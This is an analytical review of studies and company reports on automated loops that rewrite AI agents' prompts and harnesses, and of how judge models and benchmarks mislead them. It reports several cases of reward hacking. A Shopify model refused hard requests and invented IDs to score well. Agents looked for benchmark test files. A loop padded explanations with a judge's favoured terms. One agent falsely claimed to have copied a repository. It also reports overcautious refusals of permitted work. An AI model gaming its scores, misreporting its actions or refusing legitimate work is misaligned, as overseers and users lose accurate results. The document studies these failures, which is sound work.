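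The paper reports percentages, and the counts in brackets follow from its design, in which every agent attempted each task twice. The differences between the methods are small. GEPA fell "below the baseline" on the enlarged set by one trial out of 44, and RELAI-VCL finished two trials ahead of GEPA.

Transfer can be measured only from results on the 10 new tasks before phase 2. Subtracting the phase 1 successes leaves 10 successes in 20 attempts for the original agent, 7 for GEPA, 14 for Meta-Harness and 13 for RELAI-VCL. Meta-Harness did best on these unseen tasks, although the paper describes RELAI-VCL as the only method with positive transfer. If two agents were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as wide as the largest one here, 14 against 7, would be about 0.06. That calculation treats two attempts at the same task as independent, which favours finding a difference.

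The prompts are better evidence of overfitting than the scores. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in phase 1 and 195 in phase 2. It included lessons labeled with the names of particular tasks, along with exact file paths and the output needed to pass the benchmark's tests. This is partly by design, because GEPA instructs the rewriting model by default to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task." Such facts could help a shop whose future customers ask about the same refund policy, but they are useless when tasks are unrelated, as in Terminal-Bench.

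Meta-Harness made general repairs in phase 1, such as better detection of when a command had finished. In phase 2, every candidate scored worse than the existing agent, but the experiment still ended with one of those candidates. Keeping the existing agent would have avoided the resulting drop from 30 successes to 26.

RELAI-VCL rejects any change that improves the agent on new tasks but breaks tasks it could already do. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for RELAI, the company that built it, and they credit this rule for its lead over the other two optimizers. But RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the rule. Its changes also made the agent look for the benchmark's test files before finishing. If the agent found any, part of the gain would disappear in a product, where no such files exist.

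### Sixteen evolved agents

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with steadier results. It tested four existing optimizers on 97 banking tasks from the τ-bench family and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Each optimizer worked with two harnesses: MiniSWE, where it could change the agent's source code, and Codex, where it could change only the prompts and other outer parts. Each of the 16 resulting agents attempted every task eight times. The table gives the change in average success rate, in percentage points.

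| Optimizer | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| AGE (the researchers' own) | +6.6 | +7.9 | +5.9 | +3.5 |

Eleven of the 16 agents improved. For GEPA, the changes were small and as often negative as positive. A single agent's success rate typically varied by 2 to 5 points from one pass to the next, which leaves a random error of about one point in an average of eight passes. GEPA's changes of 0.8 points are within that error. Each figure also comes from a single search, and a second search could have given a different result.

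All 16 agents gained some tasks and lost others, where a task counts as covered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. HyperAgents with MiniSWE gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10 while its average rose by 5.2 points. Some of this turnover is due to chance. A task with a 10% success rate has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so one agent can easily cover it while an equally good agent does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared transcripts for 22 cases with large changes and found real differences in behavior, such as some agents having learned to preserve recovery files and others now stopping too early.

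The averages in the table include tasks that the optimizers used during the search. The study also reports each gain by group of tasks, which allows a rough comparison between training and test tasks. With Codex on the banking tasks, HyperAgents gained about 8 points on its 50 training tasks but only about 2 on the 27 test tasks. AHE gained about 6 points on the training tasks and 5 on the test tasks. Success on the test tasks improved for ten of the 16 agents.

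The results changed again when the agents were tested on a different benchmark. All four MiniSWE agents that optimizers had evolved on banking tasks became more reliable on the related τ²-bench, but all four evolved on Terminal-Bench became less reliable on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Eight of the 11 better agents cost more per attempt than the original. A GEPA search cost roughly $1,600 to $2,400.

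A-Evolve and AGE use a judge only to diagnose failures. The judge reads tool calls and their results without seeing the benchmark's scores, and its verdicts guide the next rewrite. The benchmark's checks then determine which versions to keep. A mistaken diagnosis can waste a rewrite, but a favorable verdict doesn't improve a version's chance of being kept. A team with mechanical checks for some of its criteria could likewise use a judge to diagnose failures and the checks to select versions.

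AGE's lead may be inflated, because Wang, Wang and colleagues built it by revising A-Evolve after studying the results on these two benchmarks, and its scores also include the training tasks.

### When optimization has something to fix

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and another optimizer, SkillOpt, on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt writes a file of advice that the model reads before each task. It makes at most four edits per step and keeps them only if they raise the score on a selection set. All scoring was mechanical. The table gives changes in score on held-out tasks, in percentage points.

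| Optimizer and model | HotpotQA (500 tasks) | MATH-500 (250 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, DeepSeek | −0.6 | +5.6 |
| GEPA, Qwen | 0.0 | +7.6 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek | −6.2 | +0.4 |
| SkillOpt, Qwen | −3.2 | +3.6 |

GEPA's largest gains in its original paper were on HotpotQA, but it gained nothing here. The tasks were easier because the models received the relevant paragraphs, mixed with irrelevant ones, and did not have to search for them. Both models already scored about 0.82 out of 1 with a one-line prompt, and prompts written by people lowered both scores, so there was probably little left for any prompt to improve.

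Giummarra and colleagues then read the answers behind DeepSeek's gain in mathematics. GEPA's prompt had turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and four right answers into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18, the original agent had run out of space before giving a final answer. In the other six, it had given a correct answer in a format that the checking program rejected. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. Users benefit when the agent finishes its answer, but mostly not when it only changes the format to one the program accepts. An optimizer guided by a judge could similarly learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

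Gains during the search predicted the final result poorly. GEPA's validation score for DeepSeek on HotpotQA rose by 1.3 points, but this gain vanished on new tasks. In simulations, the best of nine equally good prompts typically appeared to gain 2.6 points on the same validation set by chance. In mathematics, the validation gain was 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 expected from chance, and it persisted on new tasks.

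SkillOpt's result for Qwen on HotpotQA is harder to explain by luck. The model's score on the selection set rose by 15.6 points, from 0.62 to 0.78, while its held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Its starting score on the selection set was 20 points below its score on the held-out tasks, so the optimizer may have fixed a problem that was rare in the held-out tasks.

### What affects transfer to new tasks

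Held-out tasks show which of an agent's gains are real. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as optimizers, the final test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. This could be due to luck in the selection, harder test tasks, or both.

Large gains can persist in such a test. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used only 24 validation tasks, followed by a test on 500 tasks that shared no topics with the search. The average score rose by 0.079, with 287 tasks improving, 147 getting worse and 66 staying the same. The test used the same scoring formula as the search, so it could not reveal a flaw in the formula.

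Using a wider range of tasks during the search may also help. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each training batch mixes tasks from five benchmarks, so a change has to work for all of them. A lesson specific to one task, such as a web server's file path, would gain little.

The evidence on checking for regressions during the search is mixed. *VERSE* (2026) found that it helps. After each round, its optimizer receives data on which validation tasks the latest edit fixed or broke, and whether each change held when the task ran again. A simple form of this verification raised the score from 31.8% to 41.1%, while a search without verification found nothing better than the starting harness.

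In the study of 16 agents, however, the two strongest existing optimizers, AHE and HyperAgents, accept any version that completes its evaluation, even one with a lower score. Wang, Wang and colleagues also replayed past decisions under a stricter rule that required a higher average and limited losses. The original rules had kept the best version in 15 of 16 cases, while the stricter one kept it in only six. Rules that accept nearly everything will usually keep the best version too, which makes the first figure less impressive.

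Random failures help explain why strict rules discard good versions. Suppose an agent passes each of 20 tasks 90% of the time. An equally good rewrite has an 88% chance of failing at least one of them on a single run, so a ban on any loss would usually reject it. Rerunning the apparent losses before rejecting a change, as VERSE does, reduces this problem.

Limiting the size of edits isn't enough either, since SkillOpt allowed only four edits per step and still accepted a change that hurt DeepSeek on HotpotQA. The new advice told the model to include qualifying phrases in its answers, so it wrote "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference said "8,211". The mathematics file also contained a fact about octahedrons that apparently came from one training problem.

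An edit's content seems to matter more than its length. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an optimizer working on AIME problems that recorded that additions about particular topics hurt validation scores even when they helped in training. It spent the rest of the search removing text. But in Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, 15 of 16 specific changes beat generic reminders such as "verify the result". The useful edits describe a particular behavior, such as waiting for the customer's agreement before paying, without naming a particular test case.

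### What a self-improvement study should report

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey, classify such systems by what changes (the model's weights or the program around it) and by where the signal for the change comes from. They also separate measurement by metrics from measurement by judges. A reader needs all three facts to interpret a reported gain. The experiments above suggest several more:

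- **The role of each task.** A study should state which tasks supplied feedback, which ones selected the winner and which ones only tested it. It should also disclose earlier use of the test tasks, as Giummarra and colleagues do for their second Qwen experiment.
- **Counts as well as percentages.** "24 of 44 against 25 of 44" would have prevented much of the confusion about GEPA's transfer.
- **Gains and losses by task.** An average can rise while the agent loses abilities that some customers depend on.
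- **Unfinished answers.** Giummarra and colleagues recommend separating failures to finish or to use the right format from wrong answers.
- **Repeated searches.** When they reran the whole process for Qwen, three of the four optimized texts came out different. SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA was 0.3 points in the first run and 3.2 in the second.
- **Cost, and a fair alternative.** The budget for a search could also pay for several attempts at each task with the original agent. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares the two under equal budgets, and Wang, Wang and colleagues summarize its results as showing no consistent advantage for rewriting the harness.

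When a judge supplies the scores, a study also needs human labels on runs from both the original and the final agent, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two.

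## Company reports of loops run on a product

Companies that run improvement loops on live products can measure how real customers respond to a change, which benchmark experiments cannot do. In an A/B test, for example, they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare their behavior. But companies choose what to publish, and several of the reports below omit sample sizes or live results. Shopify and DoorDash give the fullest accounts of the steps from rubric to released change.

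### How Shopify built its judges

Sidekick is Shopify's assistant for merchants who run online stores on its platform. It answers questions about sales, fills in product forms and builds customer lists. The main account of its evaluation is a Shopify post based on a July 2025 talk by McNamara, Lafferty and Garner, *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*.

The team replaced its hand-picked test cases with a sample of real merchant conversations. At least three product experts label them on several criteria, and the team measures how well the experts agree. It then calibrates the judges against these labels. The judges' agreement with the labels rose from a kappa of 0.02, close to chance, to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. Finally, the team randomly replaces one of the people with a judge and checks whether anyone can tell.

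Shopify doesn't give the number of labeled conversations or state whether the 0.61 comes from held-out ones.

The Sidekick team tests candidate versions using a language model that plays the merchant. The model pursues the goal of a past conversation with each candidate, and the team picks the one that performs best.

### When the judge became the reward

Shopify also used its judges' scores as the reward in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier. The reward combined mechanical checks of syntax with the judges' view of whether an answer did what the merchant wanted. The model found several ways to score well without doing the task:

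- It declined difficult requests and explained why it couldn't help.
- It used customer tags, which are free-form labels, as a catch-all. Asked for customers whose status was enabled, it searched for the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status field.
- It invented IDs and used values that a field doesn't allow.

The team updated both the syntax checks and the judges to recognize these tricks. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Shopify reports that after reinforcement learning against the updated judges, the quality of whole conversations matched that of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method that imitates good examples. Shopify gives no quality score from before the updates, so the effect of the gaming on quality is unknown.

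Unnecessary refusals are hard to fix because the agent should sometimes refuse. In 2026, Toloka, which supplies human labels for Sidekick, still named them as one of two main causes of poor customer lists and analytics. In one case, the agent had just broken down transactions by location and payment type together, but then refused to continue until the merchant chose one of the two.

ZenML's *Teaching Refusal Behavior Through Automated Data Curation with LLM Judge Consensus* (2026) describes a model that builds customer lists for Shopify merchants and had learned only from successful queries. When a merchant asked for customers by occupation, which Shopify doesn't record, the model wrote a valid query that returned no customers, so the merchant couldn't tell whether the request was impossible or simply had no matches.

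Shopify added about 600 human-labeled refusals to the training data. It also had four judge models review the existing examples and kept a label only when all four agreed. The model's score rose from 0.619 to 0.798. Adding the refusals alone raised it to 0.762, so the review accounts for about a fifth of the gain. The final model wrongly refused 4.6% of the time.

### A tied benchmark and a 35% gap

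In a 2026 follow-up, Shopify describes an agent that turns a merchant's request into an automated workflow, such as one that sends an email after a certain kind of order. The company wanted to replace an agent built on another firm's model with one built on a smaller model of its own, Qwen3-32B. It had no conversations to train the model on, so it had a stronger model invent requests that could have led to workflows merchants had built by hand.

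Shopify's new model matched the old agent on 300 handwritten test cases. Shopify then gave it 1% of live traffic, and merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the old agent's. The test cases covered what the team expected merchants to ask. Real merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect outside services, and some only had questions. A more accurate judge would not have caught the problem, because these requests weren't in the test.

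The team then built a judge that grades each part of a conversation separately. They calibrated it on hundreds of human-labeled conversations and compared its scores with the activation rate. Email workflows caused 25% of the failures. Shopify reports that the team added examples for the weak areas and closed the gap in two weeks, and that the new model now serves most of the traffic at 68% lower cost.

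Shopify optimized for the judge's score and kept activation as a guardrail that must not fall. It considered activation too noisy to optimize for, which is reasonable because a merchant may leave a good workflow switched off. But the published progress chart uses the judge's score, and the post gives no later activation rate to compare with the 35% gap. The judge also helps select the conversations for the next round of training, so its score is not an independent check.

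A second 2026 follow-up covers an agent that answers merchants' questions by querying their store's data. Shopify uses the judge at almost every step. When the judge fails a conversation, several models criticize it, another model combines their criticisms into a hint, and the agent tries again with the hint. The new attempt becomes training data if the judge passes it, and otherwise a person corrects it. Shopify then uses the judge's score as the reward in further training. An attempt that the judge wrongly passes could therefore enter the training data, and the reward could reinforce the same mistake.

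Shopify recommends two tests of a judge before relying on it this much. One is to have the judge score the versions from past A/B tests and see whether it picks the known winners. The other is to make one behavior worse on purpose and check that the matching score falls. The post contains no results from either test. Shopify also claims better quality than leading general models without giving quality figures. It does give figures for cost, which falls from an estimated 27 million dollars a year to about 1 million.

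The post also advises having two experts label 25 random conversations to measure how well people agree. That sample is large enough to reveal a rubric that experts apply very differently, but too small to set a precise target for the judge. If the experts agreed on 21 of 25 pass-or-fail labels and each passed about half the conversations, kappa would be 0.68 with a margin of error of about 0.29.

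### DoorDash's grocery assistant

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes a grocery assistant at the delivery company DoorDash. One model, the orchestrator, talks to the shopper and passes jobs to specialist models that search for products or edit the cart.

The rubric has 14 pass-or-fail checks worth 100 points. Three are critical, and failing any of them fails the whole run: the cart must contain everything required, the cart must satisfy the shopper's final goal, and the assistant must not make false claims. The check for false claims is worth only 4 points, but an assistant that fills the cart perfectly still fails if it claims to have done something it didn't do. The judge skips checks that don't apply and gives credit only for confirmed actions and the final cart.

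DoorDash calibrated the judge with GEPA, which rewrote its prompt. The original prompt asked whether the key items were "correct and included". In the new one, an item counts only if the record shows that the assistant selected it; finding it in a search isn't enough. Other additions are very specific. A slice doesn't satisfy a request for a whole cake, and pre-inflated balloons must be described as inflated. The judge must also assess the first store selected, which could cause mistakes because it would penalize an assistant that corrected a bad first choice.

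The table shows how often the judge agreed with people before and after this calibration, followed by the scores it gave to two optimized versions of the assistant.

| Domain | Weight | Agreement before | Agreement after | Part-by-part optimization | Whole-system optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping execution | 50% | 90.4% | 95.0% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| Personalization and context | 20% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
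| Conversation quality | 10% | 91.1% | 99.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety and compliance | 20% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Weighted total | | 88.47% | 93.45% | 77.1% | 84.7% |

The paper's text gives a different pair of figures for overall agreement, a rise from 84.1% to 91.4%. These match the simple averages of the three domains other than safety, so both pairs probably summarize the same data. Neither pair comes with the number of labeled runs. The perfect agreement on safety would mean little if almost all of those runs were safe.

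Part-by-part optimization rewrites each specialist's prompt separately and scores it on its own short rubric. The preference-search specialist appears to have overfitted, since it was the only one that didn't improve on test examples. Whole-system optimization rewrites all the prompts together and scores complete conversations. It can fix failures between models, such as an orchestrator that doesn't pass the shopper's preferences to the specialists. It accepts a change only if the score on held-out conversations rises and safety doesn't get worse.

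Whole-system optimization beat part-by-part optimization by 7.6 points on 238 held-out conversations. The margin of error from the choice of conversations is at most about 7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But the comparison favored whole-system optimization, because its optimizer targeted the same rubric used to score the results, while the part-by-part optimizer targeted the specialists' own rubrics.

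The calibrated judge had also guided the search, and Herrera and colleagues report no human labels on the final conversations. Even if the judge's agreement with people stayed at 93.45%, the worst-case limit from Dorner and colleagues' proof would be about 13 points, well above the measured gain.

The comparison doesn't include an unoptimized version of the assistant, so it can't show how much either method helped. The totals are weighted averages of the domain scores, so they don't show how many orders failed a critical check. The result supports optimizing the parts together, but it doesn't show that shoppers got better groceries.

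### Ask DoorDash after launch

In a later post, *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) describe the company's assistant for restaurant and grocery orders. They use the same rubric and judge to score both simulated conversations and 2,000 live sessions a day. They report that quality rose by 8 points before the national launch, cutting errors nearly in half, which implies an initial error rate of a little over 16%. These figures also come from the judge, though people audit it.

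The most informative episode was DoorDash's move from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash at first scored much lower in simulation, and the team would have rejected it on that score alone. But when developers and coding agents examined the failures, they found that Flash sometimes sent a search query in a format the tool didn't accept. It also interpreted parts of the prompt differently, because the team had tuned the prompt for Sonnet. After small repairs, the two models scored about the same. DoorDash switched to Flash, response times fell by 35%, and the quality measures held in live traffic.

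Xu and colleagues write that the investigations also traced "a real share" of flagged failures to the judge or to incomplete records, not to the agent.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Both companies rely on simulated users because once a new agent replies differently from the old one, the customer's recorded answer may no longer make sense. Herrera and colleagues' simulator returns the real shopper's next message if the new agent does something equivalent to what the old one did. Otherwise, a language model writes a reply in keeping with what the shopper wanted. The researchers checked these generated replies for realism and consistency but don't report the results.

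Simulation can help even when it isn't exact. In *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) suspected that DoorDash's customer support chatbot made false statements because its prompt contained too much raw data. They replaced the raw data with a structured summary of the case and tried dozens of versions on simulated customers. False statements fell by 90% in simulation. They report that the improvement carried over to production but give no figure for production.

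Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has published direct comparisons. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 simulated ones across four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The simulated customers talked far more:

| Share of conversations | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote 50 words or fewer | 89.0% | 22.4% |
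| Customer wrote 200 words or more | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Customer sent six or more messages | 24.0% | 55.0% |

An agent that does well with talkative simulated customers might therefore struggle with a real one who types five words.

The same judges graded both sets. They ranked the same version best and the same version worst in simulation and production, but reversed the order of the other two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation of 0.74 between the two sets of scores high. With only four versions, however, two unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 26% of the time.

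The ranking also depended on the choice of simulator. A simpler simulator, without structured planning of the conversations, ranked the version that was best in production as the worst.

### Judge scores compared with live results

Nubank has also compared judged improvements with customer behavior. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports live tests of ten versions of the card-delivery agent. The tests measured the self-service rate, which is the share of cases that customers resolve without a human agent, and the transactional net promoter score (tNPS). The tNPS comes from a survey after the conversation and is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors.

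Versions with larger judged improvements generally did better with customers. The two best had failure rates 20 to 25 points below the starting version's, and tNPS rose by 37 points. A version with almost no judged improvement did little better with customers than the starting version. But the starting version could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track and reissue cards. New abilities like these would raise both the judges' scores and customer satisfaction, so the correlation is weak evidence that the judges can tell which of two prompt wordings is better. Gupta and colleagues also used the judges to exclude unpromising versions, so they can't tell how many good ones they excluded.

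The size of the judged gain was a poor guide across Nubank's different agents:

| Agent | Change in judged failures (points) | Change in tNPS (points) | Change in self-service (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | −20 to −25 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −3.5 | +40 | +2.9 |
| Credit limits | −15.0 and −11.3 (two judges) | +4.5 | +7.5 |

The debt agent had the largest gain in satisfaction but the smallest drop in failures. The judges used different criteria for each agent, so points aren't comparable across rows. All three agents improved on both live measures, which makes it less likely that tNPS rose just because the agents transferred difficult customers to people and kept the easy cases.

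Alcobaça and colleagues describe two later tests, the first with a new agent for a wider range of card problems. In simulation, its unnecessary transfers to human staff fell from 22.4% in the first draft to 16.0% in the fifth. In an A/B test, the new agent raised self-service by 4.9 points and tNPS by 36.7 points. The researchers credit the changes guided by simulation, but the A/B test doesn't show how much of the gain came from those changes, because it compared the new agent with the older card-delivery agent rather than with its own first draft.

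The second test replaced the model inside that agent with Qwen3.5. In the judges' evaluations before final adjustments, the new model failed to complete conversations less often than the existing one (22.6% against 37.6%), but failed far more often at looking up a card's status (35.2% against 2.4%). The team used the second figure to improve the prompt before going live. Self-service then rose by 8.8 points, while tNPS fell by 1.2 points, well within its margin of error. The judges' scores hadn't indicated which live measure would improve.

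*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of comparisons from Meta. Li and colleagues checked predictions made before 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant against the later changes in user engagement. They scored the predictions with F1, which here penalizes missed changes and predictions that were not confirmed. Five evaluators already in use at the company, a mix of judges and rule-based checks, scored between 0% and 46.7%. The researchers' own predictor, fitted to past experiments, scored 72.4% on the same comparisons.

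In a later test on eight new experiments, the fitted predictor scored 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction. Its main input, a model trained to predict whether users would return, scored only 34.3% alone and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. Most of the difference came from one other input, whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When both were in the same tier, the fitted predictor scored 66.7% and the return model 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that edits prompts without changing the model faces this harder same-tier case. Engagement can also differ from quality, since a user may return because the first answer didn't help.

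*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a more favorable figure for product ideas. A model's overall scores for proposed product strategies correlated at 0.67 with the strategies' A/B test results. However, the model graded written strategies, not the work of a customer-facing agent.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why a judge's close agreement with human graders isn't enough to justify releasing a change based on its score alone. Agreement is about single answers, while a release decision depends on whether changes that raise the judge's score also tend to improve customer behavior. A team can learn this only from a set of past changes for which it has measured the effects on both the judge's score and live customer behavior.

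Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, compared a judge's ratings with the results of 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. The judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for measurement noise, the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. This shows that a precise score can be almost useless for a particular decision, but not that judges in general predict poorly, because this judge rated clarity and not appeal.

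The past changes also have to resemble the next one. In one of Schultzberg's constructed examples, the effects estimated by the judge are unrelated to the live effects within each of two kinds of change, but pooling the two kinds makes the judge seem to explain 81% of the variation in live effects. Nubank's card-delivery versions mix new tools with prompt edits, so the same problem could affect Nubank's correlation.

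Even a reliable link can weaken after a team starts releasing changes on the judge's score alone, because those changes no longer go through an A/B test. Schultzberg suggests continuing to test a random share of the changes the judge would have approved.

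## A field report of loops misled by their own scores

Most of the company reports above describe loops that worked. Wahi, the AI engineer whose judge calibration appeared earlier, reports 11 ways in which scores misled loops that rewrote prompts automatically. The loops ran for several months on ten suites of 9 to 100 tasks each. Nine suites cover contracts and compliance policy, and the tenth uses the code repositories from the calibration.

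Wahi argues that a judge should only advise and that fixed rules should decide which changes to keep. The paper gives good evidence that the failures happen but much weaker evidence that the proposed safeguards prevent them.

### How the loop works

Four components share the work. Three of them only read and write text, and the fourth, the coordinator, is the only one that can run tests or change files. Each round has five steps:

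1. A critic reads the agent's prompt and the training tasks it failed, and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, so it has less reason to invent a diagnosis that suits an edit it already favors.
2. A drafter writes a small edit based on the diagnosis.
3. The coordinator runs mechanical checks on the edit, such as a limit on its size.
4. A reviewer reads the edit and decides, among other things, whether it would help on new tasks.
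5. The coordinator applies the edit, reruns the training tasks and keeps the edit unless the pass rate falls.

If an edit fails a mechanical check, the reviewer can't approve it. The drafter gets up to three attempts to fix a rejected edit. Some of the failures below happened in early versions, before Wahi had added all the safeguards.

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes: mistakes by the judge, faults in the scoring software, wrong labels and reward hacking.

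### Judges that misjudge severity

One repository contained live passwords, and its code discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave the repository 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably not help, because it had already identified the code that hid the errors and wrongly counted it as a strength.

Wahi proposes score caps instead, so that a confirmed serious fault limits the score no matter how good the rest looks. Nobody has tested the whole proposal, and similar caps did not improve agreement in two rounds of the earlier calibration.

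A judge can also be too strict about trivial faults. One contract clause contained a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal, along with a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven serious faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project to test whether judges would notice them. Only the use of simulated data changed the scores substantially. The test used a single project, so it can't show how often judges miss each kind of fault.

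### Faults in the scoring software

While a loop was calibrating the code-quality judge, one edit replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began writing prose without scores. The parser, the program that extracts scores from the judge's answer, silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The mean error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder. A person discovered the problem in an audit.

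Suppose three repositories have reference scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 5 and 4. Its mean error is 1.33. Giving all three a 3 cuts the error to 0.67, even though identical scores can't distinguish the best repository from the worst. Checking that the scores still varied would have exposed the empty rubric.

Scoring software can also reject good work. In another of Wahi's loops, an edit made the agent return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program was written for a different format and either crashed or reported 0%. A third fault was in a rule for scoring quotations. The rule divided the number of words shared with the reference by the number of words that appear in either text, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference has 30 words and the agent quotes only the 12 that matter, the quotation scores 0.4 and fails.

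*SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a similar case in software engineering. An agent set up the Apache Lucene project correctly and all 108 tests passed, but the agent scored zero because the benchmark's parser expected output from a different build tool.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much the treatment of unreadable answers can affect scores. They scored the same stored answers from five small vision-language models under different rules. On MMAD, a benchmark on industrial defects, the official rule picks the option whose spelling is closest to the answer. One model, asked about a defect, replied "The object is a nail", and the rule counted this as "Yes".

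| Model | Closest spelling | Unreadable answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The other three models answered with clear option letters, so their scores didn't change. Neither rule was accurate for the answers that the parser couldn't read. In a sample of 110 of these, the models had chosen an option in only 23%, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. The other rule, which counted them all as wrong, missed the 17% that gave the right answer in words.

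Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting the share of unreadable answers and scoring under at least two rules. This is especially useful in a loop, because a new prompt can change how often the parser fails.

When a judge returns an unreadable grade, the simplest remedy is to ask again. The data science study made up to three requests in each of up to three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned an unusable grade in 49 of its roughly 600 gradings, and asking again eventually produced a usable grade in all 49 cases. If repeated requests fail, the program should report the grade as missing instead of filling in a number.

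### Wrong labels and broken tasks

In Wahi's compliance suites, a program turned human reviewers' comments into labels. It searched for a particular phrase and labeled the clause compliant if the phrase was missing. One agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the program labeled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge marked this as a mistake because it contradicted the label. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but removed a skill it needed.

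Held-out tasks may not catch this problem, because the same program could have mislabeled them too. A person should review any rule before the loop deletes it, as well as tasks where the agent gives a good reason for disagreeing with the label.

Faulty references are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in that software benchmark, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

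Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how broken tasks affect a loop in *GEPA-Curator*. They ran GEPA on 16 website tasks that a better prompt could solve, mixed with other tasks. The agent eventually solved nearly all 16 when the other tasks were easy, but never more than 12 when the others were impossible or the judge graded them inconsistently. The experiment is small and measured success on the training tasks, but a traced example shows how the damage can occur.

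After the agent failed two impossible tasks, the optimizer instructed it to search exhaustively. The agent had previously found a guide in five actions, but with the new instruction it used all 30 allowed actions without finding it. The total score on the batch still rose from 8 to 9, so GEPA kept the instruction.

With the inconsistently judged tasks, the optimizer told the agent to take "a plausible generic action" when a request was unclear. In one task, the agent then claimed to have copied a repository when it had only looked up the command for doing so, and the judge passed it.

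Teams can screen for some broken tasks in advance. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for any coding task whose tests contradict the task's written description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught 57.0% of the contradictory tasks and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the sound ones.

### Higher scores without better work

In another of Wahi's loops, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and favored certain standard terms. The loop exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations.

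Wahi doesn't say how many explanations these percentages are based on. The suites that grade explanations have 9 to 19 tasks, and no single total in that range can produce both percentages. The two percentages probably cover different sets of tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The largest score inflation came from access to the reference answers. On 47 contract-analysis tasks, agents with access to stored answers scored 100%, while isolated agents scored 68.1%. On five smaller suites, agents scored 100% with access and 35.3% to 88.9% in isolation. Some of the difference may be because isolation also took away the agents' tools. In one isolated test, four tasks timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a file.

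Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied the same process under controlled conditions. They ran GEPA with deliberately flawed scores in three settings and separately measured the behavior they wanted. In one setting, a model linked words into a chain and had to criticize each link, and a judge then read both. The model could score higher by claiming every link was valid.

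In general, the flawed scores rose while true quality fell. The optimized prompts usually described the trick in plain language, and removing those passages improved true quality. But in this comparison the optimizer had instructions to look for such tricks, because the models had seemed reluctant to suggest them. The experiment therefore shows that people can often find a trick by reading the prompt, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary loop will produce one.

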